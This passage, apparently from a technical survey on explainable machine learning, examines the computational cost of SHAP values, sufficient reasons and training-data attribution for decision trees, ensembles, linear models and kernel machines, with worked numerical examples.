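With the input (1,1) and the row (0,0), the leaf with value 12 has p = 2 and q = 0, so each feature gains 6. The leaf with value 4 has p = 1 and q = 1, so x₁ gains 2 and x₂ loses 2. The scores are 8 and 4, which sum to F(1,1) − F(0,0) = 12. Averaging over all four possible rows with equal weight gives 5 and 3, the scores under independence.

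The running time of this version is of order T·L times the number of background rows. A small background set keeps it fast but makes the scores noisy, because their variance is inversely proportional to the number of rows.

Filom and colleagues avoid using the background set for oblivious trees, which apply the same test at every node of a level. CatBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, builds trees of this kind. Inputs that reach the same leaf of an oblivious tree have the same result on every test in the tree, so they have the same interventional SHAP values. The method computes these values once per leaf and stores them in a table. Explaining a prediction then takes only about D steps per tree, where D is the depth. Building the table takes on the order of 6^D·D steps per tree, which is about 280,000 at depth 6 and about 600 million at depth 10. CatBoost's documentation recommends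 depths from 6 to 10, so even within that range, depth has a large effect on whether the tables are worth building.

### Faster exact algorithms

TreeSHAP handles each leaf separately in its last step, although many leaves lie below the same branch. Linear TreeSHAP (Yu et al., 2022) adds up the polynomials of all leaves below a branch, then divides out the bracket of the tested feature once for the whole group. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) gives Linear TreeSHAP's running time as order L·D per tree, a factor of D less than TreeSHAP's. But *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that Linear TreeSHAP is numerically unstable.

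Quadrature is another word for numerical integration, and the Shapley value of a product has a form that suits it. Let each feature arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. If feature j arrives at time t, each other feature has arrived already with probability t. The score of feature j in a product with factors aᵢ and averages mᵢ is therefore

φⱼ = (aⱼ − mⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∏ [ (1 − t)·mᵢ + t·aᵢ ] dt,

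where the product runs over the other features on the path. For x₁ at the leaf with value 12, the only other factor is (1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2. Its average over t is 3/4, and multiplying by 12 · 1/2 gives 4.5 again.

A computer can evaluate this integral from a few values of t, without storing coefficients or dividing polynomials. A well-chosen rule with q points is exact for polynomials up to degree 2q − 1, so 8 points are enough for a path with 16 features. If the number of points stays fixed, the computation per node no longer grows with depth, but the results for longer paths have a small error. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) calls such results "ε-exact".

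The tests in *QuadraSHAP* include ensembles for five text-classification datasets, with 100 or 300 trees, up to 181,000 leaves and depths up to 100. The original TreeSHAP took 27 to 1,707 milliseconds per prediction, and Linear TreeSHAP took 7 to 87. QuadraSHAP was two to four times faster than Linear TreeSHAP on every dataset. These are the developers' own timings, but the gap between the two older methods fits the theory, since removing a factor of D matters most for very deep trees.

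Other work reduces the computation that background data requires. According to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), an earlier method called PLTreeShap preprocesses the tree and the background rows together, so the running time for n predictions and m background rows grows with m + n instead of m·n. A bank that explains a million decisions against 10,000 background rows would no longer need to process ten billion pairs.

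### Which reasons can we find in a tree?

Trees are harder to explain with a set of features than with a set of scores, but checking whether a given set is a sufficient reason is easy. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) does this by deleting every branch that contradicts the fixed values and looking at the leaves that remain. The set is sufficient if they all have the same class. With this check, the one-pass method finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason in polynomial time.

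For each leaf whose class differs from the prediction, we can list the features on its path whose tests the input fails. Changing all the features on one list sends the input to that leaf, so the shortest list is a smallest contrastive reason, which a computer can find by going through the leaves once. A smallest sufficient reason is harder to find because it must include at least one feature from every list to keep the input out of all these leaves.

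The hitting set problem is to choose as few elements as possible so that every list contains at least one of them. It is NP-hard, and small trees can encode any instance of it. We build a tree that outputs 1 when the features equal to 1 are exactly those on one of the lists, and 0 otherwise. With m lists and n features, it needs at most m·n tests. When every feature is 0, the tree outputs 0, and the smallest sufficient reasons for that output are the smallest hitting sets.

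For the lists {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}, fixing x₁ = 0 is enough to guarantee rejection, because every accepted input has x₁ = 1. A one-pass search that discards x₁ first returns features 2, 3 and 4 instead. That set is also subset-minimal, and adding more lists of this form can make it arbitrarily large while the smallest reason still has one feature.

If the guarantee only has to hold with probability δ, the one-pass method no longer works, and finding even a subset-minimal reason in a tree is NP-hard. Bassan and colleagues, who credit this result to Arenas et al. (2022), show that the problem can again be solved in polynomial time for trees if the probability only has to reach δ on average over all inputs.

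Ordyniak and colleagues examine which size limits make a smallest sufficient reason easier to find. Limiting its size to k features helps only a little. We can try all sets of up to k of the n features in time of order nᵏ, but because the problem is W[1]-hard, the exponent probably has to grow with k in any algorithm.

Limiting the number of leaves of the rarer class works better and makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, of which only five reject, and we want to explain an approval. There are five lists, one for each rejecting leaf. Features that appear on the same lists are interchangeable, so there are at most 31 useful kinds of feature. A smallest reason needs at most one feature per list, so it has at most five members. A computer therefore has to try at most about 206,000 combinations, however many features there are. The theorem also covers the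 case where the leaves of the predicted class are the rare ones. Its proof turns the tree into a logical circuit that is nearly tree-shaped and applies a general algorithm for such circuits. A depth limit has the same effect, because it limits the total number of leaves.

Non-overlapping leaves matter here too. A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules; several can match one input, and the first match decides. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that even a subset-minimal sufficient reason is coNP-hard to find for these lists, although each rule may be short and readable.

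### When the path says more than it needs to

A tree's prediction can be explained by listing the tests on the path. The features in those tests always form a sufficient reason, but not necessarily a minimal one. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) gives an example from a published tree for tic-tac-toe, with five yes-or-no features that each describe a possible move by one player. For the input (0,0,1,0,1), the tree predicts class 1, and the only subset-minimal sufficient reason consists of features 3 and 5. Any test of features 1, 2 or 4 on the path is therefore redundant.

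If feature 5 changes to 0, the prediction changes to class 0, and the only subset-minimal reason becomes features 1, 4 and 5. Changing any one of these three flips the prediction back. A reader would have to compare the path with every leaf of the other class to discover either fact.

There is no limit to how many redundant tests a path can contain. When only the last document is present, the tree that looks for one of 100 documents runs 100 tests, but the last document's presence is enough to guarantee approval, so the other 99 tests are redundant. Any tree for this function must check all 100 documents before it can reject, so the redundancy is not due to a badly built tree.

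Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that decision trees can hardly count as interpretable if that means a person can read off a succinct explanation. They still see a case for trees, because a computer can quickly remove the redundant conditions from a path. Their criterion is debatable, since a path also records how the model reached its output, which a minimal reason leaves out. But a declined applicant who receives the whole path may well try to change something that made no difference.

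### Ensembles that add and ensembles that vote

Most tree models are ensembles. Gradient-boosted models add up the outputs of many trees, and random forests for regression average them. Because SHAP values are linear, an ensemble's SHAP values are the sums or averages of its trees' SHAP values, so computation time grows only in proportion to the number of trees. For a boosted classifier, this gives scores for the log-odds, with the same caveat about scale as for logistic regression.

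This no longer works when an ensemble outputs the majority vote of its trees. Suppose each of three trees outputs a different one of three fair binary features, and the input is (1,1,0). Two trees output 1, so the ensemble outputs 1.

| Output explained | Value | Average | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of yes votes | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Majority decision | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

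Averaging the three trees' scores gives the first row, not the second. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the second row for large ensembles, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that computing SHAP values for voting ensembles of trees is #P-hard.

The proof encodes a DNF formula, which is an OR of AND terms, as a majority vote of trees. Counting the satisfying assignments of a DNF formula is #P-hard. Each of the m terms becomes a small tree that votes yes if the term is true, and another m − 1 trees always vote yes. The ensemble then has 2m − 1 trees and needs m yes votes to output 1, so it outputs 1 exactly when at least one term is true.

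| Task | One tree | Voting ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest contrastive reason | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| SHAP values | Polynomial | #P-hard |

Every task is harder for an ensemble of trees than for one tree. Neural networks don't have this gap, because a single network can simulate an ensemble of networks with little overhead.

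### Fewer trees or smaller trees?

A voting ensemble can be simplified by shrinking its trees or removing some of them. Bassan, Amir and colleagues find that all five tasks stay hard even when every tree has at most some constant size. The encoding suggests this result, because a bracket with two or three features needs only a tiny tree, and a longer formula only needs more of these trees.

Reducing the number of trees does help. Ordyniak and colleagues show how to merge a voting ensemble into one tree. They attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf corresponds to one leaf from every original tree and takes the majority class among them. With k trees of at most m leaves, the merged tree has at most mᵏ leaves, and the algorithms for single trees apply to it. Three trees with 100 leaves each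 give at most a million leaves, which is manageable, but ten such trees can give 10²⁰.

For a fixed number of trees, SHAP values therefore take polynomial time, as do all the other tasks in the table except finding a smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard for one tree already. The number of trees appears in the exponent, though, and Bassan, Amir and colleagues prove that under standard assumptions this is unavoidable. Ordyniak and colleagues work out what different limits achieve for voting ensembles:

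| What is limited | Subset-minimal sufficient reason | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest contrastive reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each tree | coNP-hard | coNP-hard | NP-hard |
| Number of trees | Polynomial for any fixed number | NP-hard even for one tree | Polynomial for any fixed number |
| Both | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable | Fixed-parameter tractable |

In the last row, it is enough to limit the leaves of the rarer class in each tree.

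For linear classifiers, by contrast, counting completions and computing SHAP values for the decision are hard even with a single classifier. With two, it is also hard to check a sufficient reason or find a smallest contrastive reason. Bassan, Amir and colleagues prove this using the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the given whole numbers add up to a target c. One classifier outputs yes if the chosen numbers sum to less than c, and the other outputs yes if they sum to more. Under their rule for ties, one yes vote out of two is enough, so the ensemble outputs yes unless the sum is exactly c. The empty set is then a sufficient reason for a yes exactly when no selection sums to c, and deciding this is coNP-complete. A smallest sufficient reason can be found for one linear classifier by sorting the features, but with five the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as hard as for neural networks.

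The difference arises because two trees can be merged into one tree of manageable size, while two linear classifiers generally cannot be merged into one. A single threshold cannot mark out the region on both sides of c.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues advise practitioners to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones if explanations matter. This is sound for ensembles whose trees vote. With 1,200 leaves in total, three trees of 400 leaves merge into a single tree with at most 64 million leaves, while twelve trees of 100 leaves can produce one with 10²⁴. The advice does not hold for SHAP values in ensembles that add their trees' outputs. TreeSHAP visits 1,200 leaves in either case, and it runs slightly faster on the shallower trees because their paths are shorter.

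## How do the data distribution and dataset size change the cost?

Under the conditional rule, correlated features can make SHAP values hard to compute even for a model that only copies one of its inputs. But trees and linear models stay tractable with correlated features under the interventional rule, and the running time then depends largely on how much data the method uses.

### A trivial model that is hard to explain

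If features are independent, SHAP values are tractable whenever the model's average output is. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that this no longer holds under the conditional rule if the features share a common cause. They use a naive Bayes distribution, which has a binary feature x₀ and n others that are independent of one another once x₀ is known. For example, x₀ could record whether a patient has an illness, and the others their symptoms.

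The model is F(x) = x₀. Its average output is the probability of the illness. Bayes' rule gives the average for any one coalition in a few multiplications, so the difficulty comes entirely from summing over all the coalitions.

Take the input where every feature is 1. Once x₀ is known, the average output is 1. Before that, it is the probability of the illness given the symptoms in the coalition. The score of x₀ is therefore

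φ₀ = 1 − Σ_S a_S · P(x₀ = 1 | the symptoms in S are present),

where S runs over all sets of symptoms and the Shapley weights a_S add up to 1. Under naive Bayes, each symptom adds a fixed amount wᵢ to the log-odds of the illness, which start at some value b. So the probability in the formula is σ(b + the sum of wᵢ over S). This is a logistic regression whose inputs record which symptoms are in the coalition, and computing φ₀ means averaging it over all 2ⁿ inputs.

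The proof then encodes number partitioning in the weights, as for logistic regression. For whole numbers k₁, …, kₙ that sum to 2c, it sets b = −m(c + 1/2) and wᵢ = m·kᵢ for some large m. A coalition and its complement have the same Shapley weight, and their probabilities again add up to about 1, unless the numbers in each sum to c, in which case they add up to about 0. So φ₀ is about 1/2 if no subset sums to c, and higher if one does. For the numbers 1, 2 and 5, no subset sums to 4, so φ₀ is about 1/2. For 1, 2 and 3, {3} and {1, 2} both sum to 3, so φ₀ is about 7/12.

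Deciding whether a score exceeds a given threshold is therefore NP-hard. This also applies to linear regression, which can copy x₀ by giving it weight 1 and every other feature weight 0, and to decision trees, which can copy it with one test. Under the interventional rule, the same model is trivial to explain because x₀ scores 1 minus its average and every symptom scores 0.

The reduction's encoding is efficient only if we specify the distribution by its log-odds. Number partitioning is hard only when the numbers are very large, and a ratio of probabilities such as e^(mk) then has exponentially many digits. The hardness result for datasets, described below, does not require such extreme probabilities.

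### Features in a chain

SHAP values are easier to compute under some correlated distributions than others. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) proves that conditional SHAP values for decision trees take polynomial time to compute when the features form a chain, where each feature depends directly only on the one before it. Marzouk and de la Higuera describe this as the first such result that does not assume independent features.

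Suppose a model takes three binary features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and outputs x₃. The first feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each later one repeats the previous value with probability 3/4. For the input (1,1,1), the average output is 1/2 if no features are known and 5/8 if only x₁ is known. If x₂ is known but x₃ is not, the average is 3/4, whether or not x₁ is known. The SHAP values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1/24, 5/48 and 17/48, which sum to 1/2.

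Once x₂ is known, x₁ gives no further information about x₃, because x₁ affects x₃ only through x₂. In a chain of d features, the average value of the last one depends only on the nearest known feature, so v takes at most d + 1 different values. Under naive Bayes, every symptom adds its own evidence about x₀, so each coalition can have a different value.

The same idea works for any product of one-feature factors, and so for each leaf of a tree. The known features cut the chain into gaps, and the unknown features in different gaps are independent given the known ones. So v(S) is a product with one factor per gap. Let W(i, j) be the factor for the gap between the known features i and j, including the model's own factor for j. Let N(j, k) be the total for all partial coalitions of k features that end at j. Then

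N(j, k) = Σ N(i, k − 1) · W(i, j),

where the sum runs over all features i before j. (Two imaginary known features mark the ends of the chain.) A computer can fill in the whole table in about d³ steps for each leaf. Running the procedure once with a given feature always known and once with it always unknown gives the totals needed for that feature's SHAP value.

Marzouk and de la Higuera prove the result with weighted automata, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and multiply by a matrix for each symbol. They represent the coalitions, the model and the distribution as automata and combine them. Conditional averages require dividing by the probability of the known values, which is the main obstacle because automata can be added and multiplied but not, in general, divided. In a chain, this probability also splits into one factor per gap, which solves the problem. The proof assumes that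 every transition in the chain has a positive probability. It extends to features that depend on a few predecessors instead of one, as in the n-gram models used for text.

A chain is a natural assumption for ordered data, such as words in a sentence or measurements over time. The columns of a table of loan applicants have no such order, so a chain would usually be only a rough approximation.

### How the rule changes the answer

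*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the interventional and conditional rules with a simpler one, the baseline rule. The baseline rule takes the values of all unknown features from one fixed reference input, so computing v(S) means running the model once.

Hidden Markov models are one class of data distributions. In these models, an unobserved state can change from one position to the next, and each feature depends only on the state at its position. The class includes Markov chains and distributions with independent features. It also includes the empirical distribution of any dataset, because the hidden state can be a row number that stays the same at every position.

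The table combines their results with those for chains. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under standard assumptions.

| Model | Baseline | Interventional, hidden Markov | Conditional, independent | Conditional, chain | Conditional, empirical or hidden Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
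| Ensembles of trees that vote | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Networks with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Adapting the polynomial for a single product shows why the interventional column is easy for trees. With a hidden state h, the bracket (mᵢ + aᵢz) for feature i becomes (mᵢ(h) + aᵢz), where mᵢ(h) is the average of the feature's factor in that state. A computer goes through the features in order, keeping one polynomial for each state. At each feature, it multiplies the polynomials by the brackets and mixes them according to the transition probabilities. This works because the interventional rule does not use what the known features reveal about the hidden state. Under the conditional rule, every known feature changes the probabilities of the states, and each coalition needs its own division.

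For linear regression, the interventional result adds little in practice, because the closed form already works with correlated features and needs only their averages. For trees, the result allows distributions beyond the dataset that TreeSHAP uses. For example, an analyst could fit a hidden Markov model to the data and still compute exact interventional values.

Marzouk and colleagues also study global SHAP values, which average a feature's SHAP values over all inputs. These also take polynomial time to compute for trees and linear models under the interventional rule. Positive and negative scores cancel in this average. The global values of all features sum to E[F] − E[F] = 0 by efficiency, and for a linear model each value is 0.

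The baseline column shows that the Shapley sum can be hard to compute even when v requires no averaging. If the input is all 1s and the reference is all 0s, the 2ⁿ coalitions produce every possible assignment of 0s and 1s, once each. To prove hardness for voting ensembles, Marzouk and colleagues take a formula with m clauses joined by "and", and add a new feature y. For each clause, one tree votes yes if the clause is true and y = 1. Another m − 1 trees always vote no, so a yes majority requires every clause to be true and y = 1. The score of y is then positive exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

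### Background rows

Under the interventional rule, the dataset usually provides a background sample of B rows, from which the method takes values for unknown features. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, show that the interventional SHAP value is then the average of B baseline SHAP values, one for each row. This follows by linearity, because v is itself an average over the rows. The running time therefore grows in proportion to B if the method handles each row separately.

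The small tree F = 12·x₁·x₂ + 4·x₁·(1 − x₂) has these scores at the input (1,1):

| Background row | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 8 | 4 |
| (0,1) | 12 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 8 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

If we draw B rows at random from a large population, the standard error of a feature's score is s/√B, where s is the standard deviation of its scores across rows. For x₁ in this table, s is about 5.2, so the standard error is 0.52 with 100 rows and 0.052 with 10,000. Each additional decimal place of accuracy requires 100 times as many rows. For any model whose output lies between 0 and 1, s is at most 1, so the standard error is at most 1/√B. For an ensemble of 500 trees with 64 leaves each, interventional TreeSHAP makes 3.2 million comparisons per prediction with 100 rows and 320 million with 10,000.

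Replacing the whole sample with a single average row gives the same scores for a linear model, but not in general. For example, let F = x₁·x₂, with half the rows at (0,0) and half at (1,1). At the input (1,1), each feature scores 1/2 against a (0,0) row and 0 against a (1,1) row, so its interventional value is 1/4. Against the average row (1/2, 1/2), each feature scores 3/8.

A single reference can also hide important features. Chen and colleagues explained an image classifier's predictions using an all-black image as the reference. Black pixels got little credit, even where they looked important, because they matched the reference. When they used 1,000 random training images as references instead, dark pixels got much more credit.

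The background rows also determine what the scores compare the input with. In another test, Chen and colleagues explained a network's prediction of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years. Compared with the general population, his age and sex mattered most. When the background was other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. Their method for networks is a fast approximation, so the exact scores may differ, but the scores depend on the background rows by definition. Adding rows reduces the sampling error only for the population they come from.

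### Stored training points

Some models keep their training data. A kernel machine, such as a support vector machine, scores an input by its similarity to stored training points. With a product kernel, the similarity is a product of one factor per feature:

F(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · k₁(x₁, x₁⁽ⁱ⁾) · … · k_d(x_d, x_d⁽ⁱ⁾).

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th stored point and αᵢ is its weight. The widely used Gaussian kernel has this form because the exponential of a sum of squared distances is a product of exponentials. With n stored points, the model is a sum of n products, and SHAP values can be computed for each product separately. The players are still the features, although other methods treat the training examples as players.

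Mohammadi and colleagues handle a missing feature by replacing its factor with 1. For a single stored point with weight α, let zⱼ be the factor of feature j. The formula for a single product then becomes

φⱼ = α · (zⱼ − 1) · Σₖ μₖ · eₖ,

where μₖ is the Shapley weight for coalitions of size k, and eₖ is the sum of the products of k different factors, chosen from all the factors except zⱼ.

The algorithm computes these sums for all features by working from both ends:

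1. Going from left to right, it stores the sums P(j, t) of all products of t factors among the first j features. Each follows from P(j, t) = P(j − 1, t) + zⱼ · P(j − 1, t − 1), with P(0, 0) = 1.
2. Going from right to left, it computes sums that already include the Shapley weights. They start at G(d + 1, t) = μₜ and follow G(j, t) = G(j + 1, t) + zⱼ · G(j + 1, t + 1).
3. For each feature, it combines the two sides: φⱼ = α · (zⱼ − 1) · Σₜ P(j − 1, t) · G(j + 1, t).

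In an example with three features, the factors are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and α = 1. The Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. For feature 2, the left side gives P(1, 0) = 1 and P(1, 1) = 0.5, and the right side gives G(3, 0) = 1/3 + 0.2/6 = 0.367 and G(3, 1) = 1/6 + 0.2/3 = 0.233. The weighted sum is 0.367 + 0.5 · 0.233 = 0.483, so the score is −0.2 · 0.483 = −0.097. The other two scores are −0.277 and −0.547. All three sum to −0.92, which equals the full product, 0.08, minus 1, the product's value when no features are known.

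Each step takes about d² operations per stored point, so the total is of order n·d². With 1,000 points and 50 features, this is about 2.5 million operations. Doubling the number of stored points doubles the time needed to explain a prediction. For a linear model, this time does not grow with the number of training rows, because the model's size does not depend on it.

Setting missing factors to 1 removes the need for a background sample. The interventional rule would combine every stored point with each of the B background rows, which would take B times as many operations. But setting the factors to 1 also changes the value function, so the scores are exact but have a different meaning. For a Gaussian kernel, a factor of 1 means that the input matches the stored point exactly on that feature. Leaving out a feature therefore treats the input as matching every stored point on that feature,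 even if those points have different values. The scores add up to F(x) minus the sum of the weights αᵢ, instead of F(x) minus the average output.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared the exact scores with estimates from sampled coalitions, using the same value function for both. They summed the relative errors of all features. With 10 features, 200 sampled coalitions gave a total error of about 0.005. With 50 features, the total was above 9 for 200 samples and still above 1 for 10,000. This measure can overstate how poorly sampling works in practice, because a tiny error in a score near zero counts as a large relative error.

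In another test, only 17 of 50 features affected the outcome. The exact method took slightly more than two seconds per prediction, while sampling methods with 500 coalitions took about 30 seconds. The exact method identified the relevant features about as well as the sampling methods, or better. The sampling methods used a background sample of 100 rows, so the results reflect differences in both the value function and the algorithm.

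The method can also explain how two datasets differ. The maximum mean discrepancy measures this difference by comparing the similarity of points within each dataset with the similarity of points across them. Every pair of points contributes a product, so the number of products grows with the square of the number of rows. In a test with 20 variables, the ten whose distributions differed between the datasets received positive scores, and the other ten received negative scores.

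### The dataset as the distribution

The conditional rule can use a dataset directly as the distribution, and v(S) is then the average output over the rows that match the input on S. Suppose the dataset has the rows (1,1,1), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the model outputs x₁, and the input is (1,1,1). If no features are known, all three rows match and the average output is 1/3. If only x₂ or only x₃ is known, two rows match and the average is 1/2. If both are known, only the input's own row matches and the average is 1. The SHAP values are 7/18 for x₁ and 5/36 for each of the others.

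Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing SHAP values is #P-hard when the distribution is given by a dataset, even though a dataset with m rows has at most m possible inputs and finding v(S) takes one pass through them. There are still 2^d coalitions, and different coalitions can match different sets of rows.

The proof uses datasets like the one in the example, where x₁ is 1 only in the input's own row. If x₁ is unknown and ℓ other rows match the coalition, the average output is 1/(1 + ℓ). The score of x₁ therefore depends on how many coalitions match each number of rows. Van den Broeck and colleagues add e extra rows that match the input on everything except x₁, which changes the average to 1/(1 + ℓ + e). Different values of e give different equations, which they solve to recover the counts. Adding columns separates coalitions of different sizes in a similar way.

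These counts are hard to compute because they include the number of hitting sets. Each of the other rows has a list of the features, besides x₁, on which it differs from the input. A coalition rules out a row if it contains at least one feature from that row's list, so the coalitions that rule out all the other rows are exactly the hitting sets of these lists. Counting hitting sets is #P-hard, even if every list has only two features.

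The problem is manageable if the dataset has very few rows. With 20 rows, there are only about a million sets of rows that a coalition could match, and we can calculate how many coalitions match each set, however many features there are. The problem is therefore hard only when the dataset has both many rows and many features.

This result applies to trees because a tree with a single test can copy x₁. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute exact conditional SHAP values for all trees and datasets. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that TreeSHAP cannot be fixed to compute these values, although its path-dependent version was originally presented as doing so. Storing the distribution as a tree instead of a table does not help, because any table of binary data can be turned into a tree at most about twice its size. Someone who wants exact scores for a tree in polynomial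 time can use the interventional rule, or keep the conditional rule and assume a simpler distribution, such as independent features or a chain.

For some datasets, exact conditional values are easy to compute but uninformative. If every feature is continuous and no two rows share a value for any feature, any one feature's value identifies the input's row. So v(S) equals F(x) for every coalition except the empty one, and each feature receives the same score, (F(x) − E[F])/d, whatever the model is. To get informative scores, we have to estimate the conditional distribution with some form of smoothing, and the scores then depend on that estimate.

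### Explaining a whole dataset at once

Using a dataset as the distribution can also make an explanation easier to find. Bassan and colleagues prove that a subset-minimal global δ-sufficient reason can then be found in polynomial time for any model, while finding a local one remains NP-hard even for trees. The difference comes from the effect of fixing one more feature.

Suppose a dataset for the model "x₁ or x₂" contains each of the four possible inputs once. We can measure how well a set of features determines predictions globally by first grouping the rows that agree on those features. The measure is the probability that two rows drawn at random from the same group, with replacement, have the same prediction, averaged over all rows.

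| Fixed features | Local probability for the input (1,0) | Global average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

Fixing x₂ lowers the local probability for (1,0), but all rows in the group with x₂ = 1 then have the same prediction. In general, if a share p of a group has prediction 1 and the rest has prediction 0, two random rows agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This function is convex, so splitting a group cannot lower the average probability of agreement.

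The one-pass method therefore works for global reasons, because if no single remaining feature can be removed, no larger set of them can be removed either. Each test only requires grouping the rows, so with d features the search needs d passes through the data. The model runs once per row to produce the predictions, and its internal structure doesn't matter, so the result also covers neural networks. SHAP values for the same dataset would require a sum over all coalitions instead of d tests.

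This fails when the reasons are local, because removing several features together can succeed where removing any one of them does not. Bassan and colleagues find a similar gap between global and local reasons when searching for the smallest one. On a fixed dataset, an efficient algorithm can find a global reason whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, but under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can guarantee this for local reasons.

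Global reasons have the same problem with continuous data as conditional SHAP values. If every row has a different value of some feature, such as exact income, fixing that feature puts each row in its own group. The feature then counts as a global sufficient reason with probability 1, even if the model ignores it. Grouping incomes into ranges avoids this, but the reason the search finds then depends on the ranges.

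## Can predictions be attributed to training examples in the same way?

The Shapley formula also works when the players are the n examples in the training data. A coalition S is then a set of examples, and v(S) is the prediction that a model trained only on S makes for a fixed test input. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that attributions to features and to training data use much the same techniques. However, computing v(S) for features means running one model on many inputs, while for examples it means training a new model for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions, or about a million models for twenty examples.

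Take three training examples with one feature, whose values are 1, 1 and 2, and give all three the label 3. A linear model without a constant has a single weight, and least squares sets it to Σxy/Σx² = 12/6 = 2. For the test input 3, the model predicts 6. If a model without data predicts 0, the eight coalitions give:

| Training examples | Prediction for the test input |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 only, or 2 only | 9 |
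| 3 only | 4.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 9 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 5.4 |
| All three | 6 |

The Shapley values are 3.35, 3.35 and −0.7, which sum to 6.

A simpler score is the leave-one-out effect, which is the full model's prediction minus the prediction of a model trained without the example. Here the effects are 0.6, 0.6 and −3. They sum to −1.8, so they do not divide the prediction among the examples. For linear models, the effects have a closed form.

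### Leaving out one example

Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per example and d columns, and let M = XᵀX. The least-squares weights w solve Mw = Xᵀy, where y lists the labels. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, give a short proof of the effect of removing examples. For a single example i, it goes as follows:

1. Move example i's contribution to M over to the right-hand side. This gives (M − xᵢxᵢᵀ)w = Σⱼ xⱼyⱼ + xᵢeᵢ, where the sum runs over the other examples and eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀw is the residual, the model's error on example i.
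2. The weights w₋ᵢ of a model trained without example i solve the same equation without the last term. Subtracting gives (M − xᵢxᵢᵀ)(w − w₋ᵢ) = xᵢeᵢ.
3. Define the leverage of example i as hᵢ = xᵢᵀM⁻¹xᵢ. Since (M − xᵢxᵢᵀ)M⁻¹xᵢ = (1 − hᵢ)xᵢ, the solution is w − w₋ᵢ = M⁻¹xᵢ · eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

Multiplying by the test input x* gives the change in the prediction:

F(x*) − F₋ᵢ(x*) = (x*ᵀM⁻¹xᵢ) · eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

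The first factor measures how similar the test input is to the training input. The second is the error the model would make on example i if that example were left out of training. Leverage, which lies between 0 and 1, is the amount the prediction for xᵢ rises when the label yᵢ rises by 1.

In the example, M = 6, and the formula reproduces the effects found by retraining:

| Example | Similarity | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out effect |
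|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 | −3 |

According to *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014), finding the influence of every example takes about as much computation as one least-squares fit and requires no retraining.

A common approximation, the influence function, measures how the prediction responds to a tiny change in an example's training weight and extrapolates linearly to full removal. For least squares, this amounts to leaving out the division by 1 − hᵢ. The approximate effects in the example are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the last is a third of its true size. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this error can make the method pick the wrong example as the most influential.

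### Leaving out a group

The same argument works for a group S of k examples. Let s and e list their similarities to the test input and their residuals, and let H be the k × k table with entries hᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀM⁻¹xⱼ. Then

F(x*) − F₋S(x*) = sᵀ(I − H)⁻¹e,

where I is the identity matrix. The diagonal of H contains the leverages, and the other entries are cross-leverages, which measure how much two examples overlap. If all the cross-leverages are zero, the inverse treats each example separately and the individual effects add up exactly. A cross-leverage is never larger in size than √(hᵢhⱼ), so the effects in a small group nearly add up when its leverages are small.

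They are not small in the example. Removing examples 1 and 3 leaves a model that predicts 9, so their joint effect is −3, while their individual effects sum to −2.4. Once example 3 is removed, removing example 1 makes no difference, because example 2 is identical to example 1.

Hu and colleagues describe two ways in which additivity fails. In amplification, a group has a larger effect than its members' effects combined. They prove that removing c identical copies of an example with leverage h has

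c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one copy. Examples 1 and 2 are copies with leverage 1/6, so removing both has 2.5 times the effect of removing one, or 1.5 instead of 1.2. The ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1. In cancellation, adding an example to the group makes the joint effect smaller.

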